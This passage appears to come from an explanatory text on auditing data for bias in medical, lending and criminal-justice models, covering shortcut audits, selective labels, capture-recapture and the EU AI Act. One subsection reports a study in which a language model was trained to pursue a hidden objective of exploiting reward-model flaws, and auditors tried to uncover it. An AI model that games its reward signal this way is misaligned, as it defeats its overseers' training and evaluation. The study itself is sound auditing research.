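Other audits look for shortcuts, which are features that predict the label but have nothing to do with the disease, like the markers that revealed which hospital had taken an X-ray. In *Data AUDIT*, Pavlak, Drenkow and colleagues (2023) measure the utility and detectability of each recorded attribute of an image, such as the camera or the clinic. Utility is how much knowing the attribute helps to predict the label, and detectability is how well a model can infer the attribute from the image. A model can exploit an attribute as a shortcut only if both are high.

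They measure utility by mutual information. With A for the attribute, Y for the label and H for uncertainty in bits, it is

utility = H(Y) − H(Y | A)

Suppose half of a set of skin photos show cancer, so that the uncertainty about any one photo is 1 bit. If 90% of the photos from one camera show cancer and 10% of those from the other, an auditor who knows the camera has only 0.47 bits of uncertainty left, and the utility is 0.53 bits. If the rate is 50% for both cameras, the utility is zero. (The published scores also include adjustments that make different attributes comparable.)

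To measure detectability, Pavlak and colleagues train a network to predict the attribute from the image and compare its predictions with the truth. This has a pitfall. If most photos from one camera show cancer, a network can guess the camera by recognising cancer, even if the cameras leave no trace. They therefore measure how much the predictions reveal about the attribute among images with the same label:

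detectability = mutual information between A and its prediction, given Y

As a test, the researchers invented a tag and assigned it mostly to malignant images, without changing the images. Networks predicted the tag much better than chance. When the researchers compared only images with the same diagnosis, the apparent information about the tag disappeared, so the audit correctly found no trace of the tag in the images.

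They also planted visible changes in 36 combinations, each pairing a type of change with a strength of association with cancer. The audit detected 32. All four it missed involved image compression so light that it had practically no effect on models trained to diagnose cancer. When two changes were equally informative about the label, the more detectable one usually did more damage.

The researchers knew which images they had changed and gave the audit that information as a column in the data. The experiments therefore show that the audit can assess a suspected shortcut, but not that it can find one nobody has recorded.

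When Pavlak and colleagues applied the audit to HAM10000, a popular collection of skin images from two sites, the most worrying attribute was the source of the image. They left age, sex and the lesion's location on the body out of the ranking because these are medically relevant to the diagnosis, a judgment based on medical knowledge rather than the audit's scores.

Drenkow, Pavlak and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI*, extended the method to text and tables under the name G-AUDIT. They also applied it to a larger collection of 25,331 skin images, with these results for some of the attributes:

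| Attribute | Utility | Detectability |
|---|---|---|
| Year of collection | 0.052 | 0.862 |
| Original height of the image | 0.050 | 0.887 |
| Patient's age | 0.035 | 0.112 |
| Patient's sex | 0.003 | 0.168 |
| Patient's skin colour | 0.000 | 0.424 |

An image's height has no medical meaning, but it can indicate which camera or clinic produced the image. Networks could still detect the original height after the researchers resized every image to the same dimensions. To estimate how much harm such a shortcut could do, the researchers planted an equally informative watermark, then tested models on images where the watermark pointed to the wrong diagnosis. The AUC fell by about 0.2. This is a worst case, since a real clinic is unlikely to have a camera whose associations with diagnoses are exactly reversed.

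The score of zero in the last row means only that skin colour does not help to predict the labels in this collection. A model could still be less accurate on dark skin. Doctors could also have missed more cancers on dark skin, which would distort the labels that the audit treats as correct.

In a set of intensive care records, many of the most detectable attributes were missing values, such as an unrecorded temperature. A model that predicts death could learn what staff chose to measure instead of how ill the patient was.

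Drenkow and colleagues also examined 5,201 passages from medical records, which experts had labelled for stigmatising language about patients. In two of the three tasks, the medical specialty was more informative about the label than race or sex. The researchers point out that a model that relied on specialty could still treat Black and white patients differently, because the specialties serve different people. About 95% of the paediatric patients in these records, for example, were Black.

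Besides inputs and labels, G-AUDIT needs a record of the attribute being tested. For the skin images, the researchers dropped every image with a missing attribute, which is itself a form of selection. The auditor should also know whether the label causes the inputs, as when a disease changes a scan, or the inputs cause the label. If the inputs cause the label, the label is a collider, and comparing only examples with the same label could create a false association. A doctor then has to judge whether a high-scoring attribute is a shortcut or a real sign of disease. Drenkow and colleagues rightly describe the audit's output as hypotheses.

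### How many examples a group needs

Another approach compares how much data a model needs to learn about each group. Gulamali, Sawant and colleagues (2025) do this with a statistic called AEquity in *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care*. They train a small network to compress and then reconstruct one group's data, using samples of different sizes. They estimate how many examples the group requires by measuring how quickly the errors fall as the sample grows, and report the result on a scale where each additional point means twice as many examples.

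The first test used the health-cost data and needed only 1,024 patients. By this statistic, chronic conditions were a better label than cost. With total cost as the label, the estimates for high-risk Black and white patients differed by 0.47 points, or a factor of about 1.4. The result agrees with the medical evidence against using cost as the label, though this is a single case.

They next used the statistic to decide whose chest X-rays to add to a training set. For each of nine findings, they chose either a balanced sample or extra images from one group. The gap in AUC between Black and white patients shrank for all nine, by 29% to 96.5%.

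Performance did not always improve when the gap shrank. For atelectasis, a partly collapsed lung, the AUC rose from 0.64 to 0.69 for Black patients and slightly for white patients. For consolidation, in which fluid fills part of the lung, the gap shrank but the AUC fell by 0.04 in both groups. The benefit also depended on the model. With a larger network, the widest gap, for collapsed lungs, fell only from 0.074 to 0.070.

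The third test used a US health survey to predict who would die. The statistic differed between Black and white people by 1.00 points for deaths within one year and 0.60 points for deaths within five, so Gulamali and colleagues recommended the five-year label as less biased. This is the least convincing of their results. Deaths are harder to misrecord than most outcomes, so a difference in how easily a model learns them is weak evidence that the label is wrong. A hospital that needs to know who is likely to die this year also can't switch to a five-year forecast, because that would change what it predicts.

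Gulamali and colleagues acknowledge that the statistic can't identify the cause of a difference if the data don't include that cause. An auditor might infer from it that one group's illnesses are more varied, but could not confirm that poor access to care was the reason. They also did not check the X-ray labels for bias, because they had no better labels to compare them with.

### A blind search for a hidden objective

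In all of these studies, the audit's designers knew what kind of bias they were looking for. In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues, mostly at the AI company Anthropic, tested auditors who did not know what to look for. They trained a language model to have a hidden objective, then asked four teams to investigate it for anything worrying.

The objective concerned reward models, which score a chatbot's answers during training. Marks and colleagues wrote fictional documents describing flaws in these scores, such as a preference for recipes that contain chocolate, and trained the language model on them. They then trained it to exploit some of the flaws. The model also exploited others that it had encountered only in the documents, so it had apparently learned the general aim of getting high scores from reward models.

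Three teams had the model's weights and its training data, and all three discovered the objective. Their methods included searching the training data, probing the model's internal activity and testing its behaviour. The fourth team could only send the model prompts and read its answers, and it did not discover the objective.

This is encouraging for anyone who wants auditors to have access to training data, but the successful teams also had another advantage, so the exercise can't show how much the data contributed. The search was also easier than it would be for most biases, because the training data described the flaws in plain words. If doctors diagnose people in group B only when their illness is more severe than other patients', the hospital's file is unlikely to contain a document that says so.

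### What European law asks providers to examine

The EU's AI Act lists what providers of high-risk systems have to consider (Article 10, in the European Commission's consolidated text of July 2026), but it does not prescribe any of these tests. Only some of the listed items correspond to checks that researchers have tested.

| Article 10 requires | Closest check | What the check lacks |
|---|---|---|
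| Data that are sufficiently representative of the people the system is for | Counting each group | The makeup of that population, and whether selection depended on the outcome |
| Attention to how people collected and labelled the data | Utility and detectability of recorded attributes | Anything nobody recorded |
| Stated assumptions about what the data are supposed to measure | Comparing several labels | A label known to be sound |
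| Examination for biases, especially where outputs influence later inputs | Measures of label bias and group-revealing inputs | Any information about earlier decisions |

The last row shows the largest gap. None of the experiments planted a feedback loop, although the law specifically mentions them. One of the Act's recitals, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, warns that biases in historical data tend to grow gradually as systems' results feed back into that data.

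Article 10 is also broader than a strict dataset audit because it allows a combination of datasets to meet the standard where no single one does, and it requires providers to identify gaps in their data and say how they could fill them. The data must be as complete and free of errors as possible, which a provider could take as a reason to fill in blanks or delete incomplete records. Doing so would make selective labels and biased exclusions harder to detect.

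The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in July 2026 and postponed these duties. According to the National Law Review, it moved the deadline for stand-alone high-risk systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. These include systems used in hiring, education, credit and law enforcement. The amended timetable in ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application* gives the same date.

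To compare groups, an auditor has to know who belongs to which one, but European data protection law restricts the use of sensitive data such as ethnicity and health. *Article 4a* of the amended Act (artificialintelligenceact.eu) makes an exception for providers of high-risk systems, who may process such data where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. But a bank that never recorded its borrowers' ethnicity would still have to ask them or guess.

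## Evidence from outside the dataset

External evidence is information that a dataset lacks, such as the ethnicity of a bank's borrowers, which the bank can collect by asking them. Some external evidence, such as a census figure, is easy to get, while other kinds take years to gather. Auditors have to choose evidence according to the bias they suspect, because evidence that would reveal a bad label may be useless for finding people missing from the dataset.

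### A second label

If the hospital's doctors missed half of the ill people in group B, 100 of the 900 people they marked healthy are ill. An auditor can check this with a validation sample, a random subset of people whose outcome someone measures again by a more reliable method.

If one in nine of the 900 is ill, re-examining 26 of them gives a 95% chance of finding at least one, which would be enough to detect the problem. Measuring its size takes more re-examinations. If 11 of 100 people re-examined are ill, the estimated risk in group B rises from 10% to 20%, give or take about six percentage points.

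Patients have to be sampled at random, since doctors who re-examine only the patients they worry about will overestimate how many diagnoses they missed. *The path toward equal performance in medical machine learning* also suggests reviewing some existing records more closely. This is cheaper than examining people, but it won't reveal a disease nobody looked for.

Another option is a second imperfect label for everyone, such as prescriptions for heart drugs. Suppose pharmacy records point to 80 ill people in group B, and 40 of them are among the 100 whom doctors marked as ill. The pharmacy records therefore include 40% of the people the doctors found. If they include 40% of all ill people too, the total is

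100 × 80 / 40 = 200

Epidemiologists call this capture–recapture, after a way of counting wild animals. It assumes that the two labels miss ill people independently and that neither marks healthy people as ill.

Two labels can easily share a bias. Suppose that 75 of the 200 ill people never see a doctor, so they have neither a diagnosis nor a prescription. If the labels are independent among the other 125, both labels will cover 64 people, and the formula will give 100 × 80 / 64 = 125 ill people. The second label still shows that doctors missed people, but it greatly understates how many. A household survey with physical examinations would be a better check because its errors have different causes.

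Linking medical and pharmacy records also threatens privacy, because the combined file can reveal more about a person than either source alone. A validation sample limits this risk to a few hundred people. An auditor using capture–recapture needs only the three totals, which a trusted third party could supply without releasing the linked records. Asking patients for consent gives them more control but can reintroduce selection bias if sicker people are more likely to refuse.

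### Testing or approving some people at random

When decisions determine whose outcomes anyone sees, the decision-maker can make a few of them by lottery. For the manager who hired fewer people from group B, the two explanations that fit his records make different predictions about the people he rejected:

| Rejected applicants who would do well | He set a higher bar for B | B had more weak applicants |
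|---|---|---|
| Group A | 20% | 20% |
| Group B | 35% | 20% |

Hiring 200 rejected applicants at random from each group would usually be enough to tell the explanations apart, but it would be expensive, because 130 to 160 of each 200 would not do well in the job. The test works only if supervisors judge these employees fairly, which they may not do if they know who was hired at random.

Random tests of patients work the same way. If a hospital tests a random 5% of the people whom doctors would have sent home, each positive result among them represents 20 people. The hospital has to record who was eligible for random testing and their probability of being selected, or a later auditor won't be able to use the results.

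Random decisions can harm people. Detaining defendants by lottery would be unjust, and releasing them that way might endanger others. The risks are smaller when a lottery can only add a benefit, such as a blood test for someone who would otherwise not get one. Even then, an invasive test can injure a patient, and a loan can leave a borrower with a debt they can't repay. Decision-makers can reduce the harm by using lotteries only for borderline cases, where either choice is defensible, but they will learn little about people far from the borderline. Not running a lottery can also harm people, since doctors may keep missing the same patients for years.

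### Lenient and strict judges

Courts often assign cases to judges in ways that have nothing to do with the defendants. If one judge is stricter than another, some people whom the strict judge detains will resemble people whom the lenient judge releases. Suppose each judge sees 100 comparable defendants:

| | Strict judge | Lenient judge |
|---|---|---|
| Released | 50 | 90 |
| Released and missed their court date | 5 | 18 |
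| Share of released people who missed it | 10% | 20% |
| Possible share if the judge had released everyone | 5–55% | 18–28% |

If judges released typical defendants, the third row would show roughly equal rates. The difference is a sign that the strict judge's released defendants are unusually reliable, and a model trained on them would underestimate the risk of releasing everyone else. Because the two sets of defendants are comparable, the narrower range of 18–28% applies to both.

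*Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) describes several methods that use such differences, including some that produce bounds like these. Economists call the assignment to a judge an instrumental variable. It must affect whether defendants go free without otherwise affecting whether they appear in court.

The contraction method from *The Selective Labels Problem* uses the same differences in leniency between judges to compare their decisions with a model's. For example, a lenient judge might release 900 of 1,000 defendants, while a stricter one releases 800 of a comparable 1,000.

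1. Take the 900 people whom the lenient judge released.
2. Rank them by the model's predicted risk.
3. Remove the 100 with the highest risk, as if the model had detained them. The release rate now matches the stricter judge's.
4. Count how many of the remaining 800 missed their court date.
5. Divide by 1,000 and compare the result with the stricter judge's.

If 180 of the 900 missed court and the model removed 60 of them, 120 remain, or 12% of all defendants. If 140, or 14%, of the stricter judge's defendants missed court, the model would have done better. This comparison doesn't require guessing how detained people would have behaved, because the lenient judge released all 800.

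*Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2017) studied bail decisions in New York City by dividing judges into five groups by leniency and comparing cases from the same courthouse, month and day of the week. The most lenient group released 82.9% of defendants. The next most lenient group detained 6.6 percentage points more, and missed court dates fell by 9.9%. Detaining the same number of additional people, starting with those a model predicted to be riskiest, would have reduced missed court dates by 20.1%. Only a third of the additional people the judges detained came from the riskiest 12% of defendants.

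Contraction also assumes that, at each level of predicted risk, the people lenient judges release are no safer on average than those stricter judges release. If lenient judges were especially good at spotting dangerous people from their demeanour, contraction would wrongly attribute that skill to the model. Kleinberg and colleagues argue that this did not explain their results.

The method can only make a lenient judge's decisions stricter. It can't show what would have happened if a model had released some of the 17.1% of defendants whom even the most lenient judges detained. To study that, Kleinberg and colleagues filled in the missing outcomes with those of released defendants who had similar records. They estimated that ranking everyone by predicted risk would reduce missed court dates by 24.7% with no increase in detention.

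The evidence for this larger claim is weaker, since judges may have detained people for good reasons that aren't in the records. But there is some evidence that those reasons did little to improve the judges' decisions. A model that learned to imitate the judges from the recorded facts alone made better decisions than they did.

Contraction requires no new decisions, but it needs many comparable cases and a record of which judge decided each one. It also cannot help with a kind of defendant whom every judge detains. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* proposes filling this gap by assuming that cases experts consistently reject would have had bad outcomes. The assumption is reasonable when the experts agree because of shared knowledge rather than shared prejudice.

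### Associations that should be absent

A negative control is a pair of things that should be unrelated in sound data. In 2006 Lisa Jackson and colleagues used one to study flu vaccination in Americans aged 65 and over. During the flu season, vaccinated people had a 44% lower risk of death than unvaccinated people. But before the season began, when there was little flu for the vaccine to prevent, their risk was already 61% lower. Healthier people probably got vaccinated more often, which made the vaccine look more effective than it was.

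An auditor could test an X-ray model on only the corners of each image. The corners contain no lung, so the model should do no better than guessing. If it can still predict pneumonia, it has probably learned to recognise the hospital's markers.

Negative controls can also help find missing patients. Suppose a national survey shows that broken wrists are equally common in groups A and B, but the hospital's file has half as many in group B. Group B's low recorded rate of heart disease then looks suspicious, because the same obstacles may keep both kinds of patient away.

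The controls are easy to use because they often need no new data, only the knowledge that an association should be absent. They are informative only if the suspected bias would affect the control too. Equal rates of broken wrists would be weak evidence that the heart disease figures are right, since a broken wrist hurts enough to bring almost anyone to a hospital, while heart disease may cause no symptoms for years.

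### A second site

Data from elsewhere can expose associations that hold only where the original data came from, as the chest X-ray studies did. An auditor should look for a site that differs in the practice suspected of causing the bias. If one hospital tests 60% of its patients, a hospital that tests everyone is more informative than ten that follow the first hospital's testing rules.

If a model does worse at the second site, it may have learned a shortcut specific to the first, but the patients might also be harder to diagnose or the labels less accurate. The auditor has to assume that the patients at the two sites are otherwise comparable, or adjust for the differences between them. Hospitals may also be reluctant to share their records, although they can often test the model themselves and report the results.

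### A trial of the deployed system

When a model changes the outcomes it predicts, the most direct evidence comes from using it in some randomly chosen places and not others. A cancer service that gave the radiotherapy model to a randomly chosen half of its clinics would find that fewer patients with fast-growing tumours survived in those clinics than in the others.

To detect a feedback loop, a trial must keep the places separate and run long enough for new data to affect the model, which the Los Angeles policing trial did not do. It also needs enough places to rule out coincidence, so such trials are usually among the most expensive sources of evidence. A trial may harm patients, but so may a hospital that introduces a harmful model everywhere. The organizers can agree in advance to stop the trial if one group of clinics does clearly worse.

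A trial tests the whole system, including how people respond to the system's advice, but it doesn't identify the source of the harm. It also needs a sound measure of success. If a trial of the care management programme counted only medical costs, it would repeat the mistake in the original label.

### What the data allow without more outcomes

Sometimes nobody can collect the missing outcomes. An auditor can still work out which answers the data allow.

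Suppose a hospital tests 60% of its patients with a reliable test, and 10% of those are positive. The positive patients make up 6% of the total. If none of the untested patients are ill, the prevalence is 6%. If they all are, it is 6% + 40% = 46%. Stronger assumptions about the untested patients give a narrower range:

| Assumption about untested patients | Possible prevalence |
|---|---|
| None | 6–46% |
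| Their odds of illness differ from tested patients' by a factor of at most 5 | 6.9–20.3% |
| Their odds differ by a factor of at most 2 | 8.1–13.3% |
| They are ill no more often than tested patients | 6–10% |
| They are ill exactly as often as tested patients | 10% |

The limit on the odds comes from *Hidden Tails* (Mansouri, 2026). The odds among tested patients are 1 to 9, so a factor of 2 allows odds of 1/18 to 2/9 among untested patients, or a risk of 5.3% to 18.2%. The prevalence is then between 8.1% (6% + 0.4 × 5.3%) and 13.3% (6% + 0.4 × 18.2%).

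None of these assumptions comes from the data. The assumption that untested patients are ill less often is plausible if doctors test the people who look worst, but not if many ill people can't get a test. Testing a small random sample of the untested patients can replace these assumptions. If the hospital tests 100 of them and 5 are positive, the estimated overall prevalence is 8%, with a margin of error of about two percentage points.

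Sensitivity analysis measures how wrong an assumption would have to be to change the conclusion. Suppose the figures above describe group A, while in group B doctors test 80% of patients and 20% of those test positive. Without assumptions, the prevalence is 6–46% in A and 16–36% in B, so either group could have more illness. If the odds of illness differ between tested and untested patients by a factor of at most 2, the ranges are 8.1–13.3% and 18.2–22.7%, so B has more. The ranges begin to overlap at a factor of about 3.6. The auditor can then ask doctors whether a difference that large is believable.

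Epidemiologists have a more general version called quantitative bias analysis, in which they state plausible error rates and recalculate the result. If doctors mark 10% of group B as ill, then

true risk = (10% − share of healthy people marked ill) / (share of ill people marked ill − share of healthy people marked ill)

Suppose doctors mark 10% of people as ill. If they find between 50% and 80% of ill people and never mark a healthy person as ill, the true risk is between 12.5% and 20%. If they instead mark 2% of healthy people as ill, the true risk is between 10.3% and 16.7%. Analysts can draw thousands of error rates from their plausible ranges to see how much the result varies. The ranges matter more than the number of draws, and a validation sample is a good source for them.

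### Accuracy limits and large errors

Missing outcomes don't always prevent a firm conclusion. Suppose a bank approved 80 of 100 similar applicants, and 70 of those 80 repaid. A new algorithm would reject all 100. Whatever the 20 it turned down would have done, at least 70 of the algorithm's rejections would be mistakes, while approving everyone would cause at most 30. If two equally large groups each include 100 such applicants, approving all of them instead would improve accuracy for both groups without widening the gap in approval rates.

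*Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (Liu, Molinari and Velez, 2026) develops a general method for such cases. An algorithm is on the fairness–accuracy frontier if no alternative with the same inputs can improve accuracy for either group, or narrow the gap between the groups, without doing worse on another of these three measures. Whether an algorithm is on the frontier can matter in court, because American employment law can require an employer to adopt a less discriminatory alternative that serves its needs.

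When outcomes are missing, both the algorithm's accuracy and the frontier are uncertain. Liu and colleagues measure accuracy by the share of wrong decisions and fairness by the difference in approval rates. They derive a test for whether any possible values of the missing outcomes would put an existing yes-or-no algorithm on the frontier. If none would, they construct a single alternative that is more accurate for both groups and no less fair, whatever the missing outcomes are. If some would, the records alone can't show that the algorithm is inefficient. They have not yet applied the method to real data.

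An average can also hide a model's worst mistakes. Mansouri studies the average error among the people a model predicts worst, such as the worst 5%. In one example, outcomes are recorded for a quarter of people, and half of those are ill. On the recorded outcomes, a model that calls everyone healthy looks as good as one that calls everyone ill. If everyone without a recorded outcome is healthy, the first model misclassifies 25% of the half it predicts worst, and the second misclassifies 100%. If they are all ill, the figures are reversed.

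Mansouri also calculates which missing outcomes an auditor should try to recover first. The best choices are cheap to recover, have uncertain outcomes and would make a large difference to the model's serious errors. If a model gives a borrower a 50% chance of default, for example, the error is the same whether or not they repay, so finding out doesn't help. In an experiment with loans whose repayment was known but hidden, recovering about 16% of the hidden outcomes in this order removed a median of 61% of the uncertainty, compared with 16% when choosing at random. However, an auditor who chooses at random can check the assumed limit on the odds for every kind of borrower.

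### Fragile fairness tests

Real datasets often have several faults at once. In *The Fragility of Fairness*, Fawkes, Andrews and colleagues (2024) examined 14 datasets that researchers commonly use to test fairness methods. They looked for three problems: proxy labels, samples that left out part of the relevant population, and outcomes that depended on another policy of the same organisation, such as a bank's interest rates. Every dataset had at least one, and about 60% had all three.

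They also built a sensitivity analysis tool that needs only each person's group, recorded outcome and prediction. A user draws a causal diagram of the suspected fault and states a limit, such as "at most 5% of the labels are wrong". The program then finds the smallest and largest values of a fairness measure that fit the data and the assumptions.

The results were often discouraging. On the income data, they tested a model trained to have equal error rates in both groups. If up to 5% of the labels were wrong and up to 5% of the population were missing, the gap in error rates could be as large as mathematically possible. This is a worst case, but small faults could matter this much if they fall mostly on a small group. For example, if high-income women are only 4% of a dataset, a 5% limit allows all their labels to be wrong.

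The least fragile measure was how often a model gives each group a positive prediction, because it doesn't use the outcome. For the same reason, it can't show whether the predictions are right. The most fragile measures compared how often the model's positive or negative predictions were correct in each group.

An added assumption can remove the uncertainty. In the reoffending data, the label shows only who was convicted of a new offence. Suppose there are no false convictions and, within each group, a reoffender's chance of being convicted is unrelated to the model's prediction. Convicted reoffenders are then typical of all reoffenders in their group, so the model misses the same share of both. But the assumption fails if the model uses where people live and police catch a larger share of offenders in some neighbourhoods. Fawkes and colleagues sensibly recommend starting with few assumptions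 and adding others one at a time, to show which ones affect the result.

### Guessing who belongs to which group

American lenders, insurers and regulators that have no record of people's race sometimes infer it from names and addresses. The standard method combines how common a surname is in each racial group with where members of that group live. A newer version adds first names.

Xin, Hooker and Huang (2026), in *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits*, tested the newer version on about 1.85 million voters in North Carolina who had reported their race. They matched each voter to the average car insurance premium for a standard driver of the same age and gender in the same postal area, then calculated how much more each group paid per month than white voters:

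| | Reported race | Inferred race | What mislabelling alone would produce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | $2.66 | $3.42 | $1.71 |
| Hispanic | $3.55 | $3.32 | $2.52 |
| Asian | $2.04 | $1.77 | $1.68 |

Mislabelling mixes the groups. Only 74% of the people the method labelled Black had reported being Black, as had 11% of those it labelled white. If the errors were otherwise unrelated to premiums, this mixing would shrink the gap for Black voters from $2.66 to $1.71. Instead, the gap was larger with inferred race than with reported race, because both the errors and the premiums depended on where people lived. After adjustment for age, gender, income, poverty and unemployment, the gap was still $2.27 with inferred race and $1.74 with reported race.

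The premiums in this study varied only by place, age and gender, which probably made errors based on location unusually important. Even so, the table shows that an auditor can't assume that guessing customers' race makes a gap look smaller. Asking a random sample of customers their race would show how the guesses err, as long as willingness to answer doesn't depend on race or premiums.

Missing group labels may do less damage to some other audit decisions. Tomar (2025), in *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?*, repeatedly compared five ways of training models on US census data. Hiding some or all of the group labels during training changed which method the audit recommended in 37.3% of comparisons. Keeping the labels complete but changing the random seed, and with it the sample, changed the recommendation in 53.8%, so the recommendations were unstable even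 with full information. Tomar always used the complete labels to measure fairness, so the experiment doesn't show that an auditor can do without them.

### The least evidence for each bias

The table lists the least evidence that could reveal each bias. Measuring the bias usually takes more.

| Source of bias | Least evidence that could reveal it | What must be true |
|---|---|---|
| Too few people from one group | The group's share of the target population | Both sources define the group in the same way |
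| Health affects who enters the data | Outcomes for a random sample of the target population | Taking part doesn't depend on health |
| Engineers dropped records unevenly | Counts of dropped records by group and outcome | The original records were sound |
| The model recognises the site | Data from a site with different practices | The second site doesn't have the same shortcut |
| Past treatment hides a risk | Outcomes for similar patients who went without the treatment | They were equally ill to begin with |
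| Earlier decisions determined whose outcomes are known | Outcomes for a random sample of the others, or a comparison of lenient and strict decision-makers | Nearly everyone in the sample takes part, or chance determines who decides each case |
| The label or instrument errs differently by group | A better measurement for a random sample of each group | The new measurement doesn't share the old one's errors |
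| Past decisions shaped the records | A log of all decisions and their probabilities | Each decision was equally likely to uncover what it was looking for |
| Using the model changes outcomes | A randomised trial of the deployed system | The trial is long enough and its sites don't affect one another |
| Another model passed on a trait | Tests of the new model before and after training | The tests bring out the right trait |
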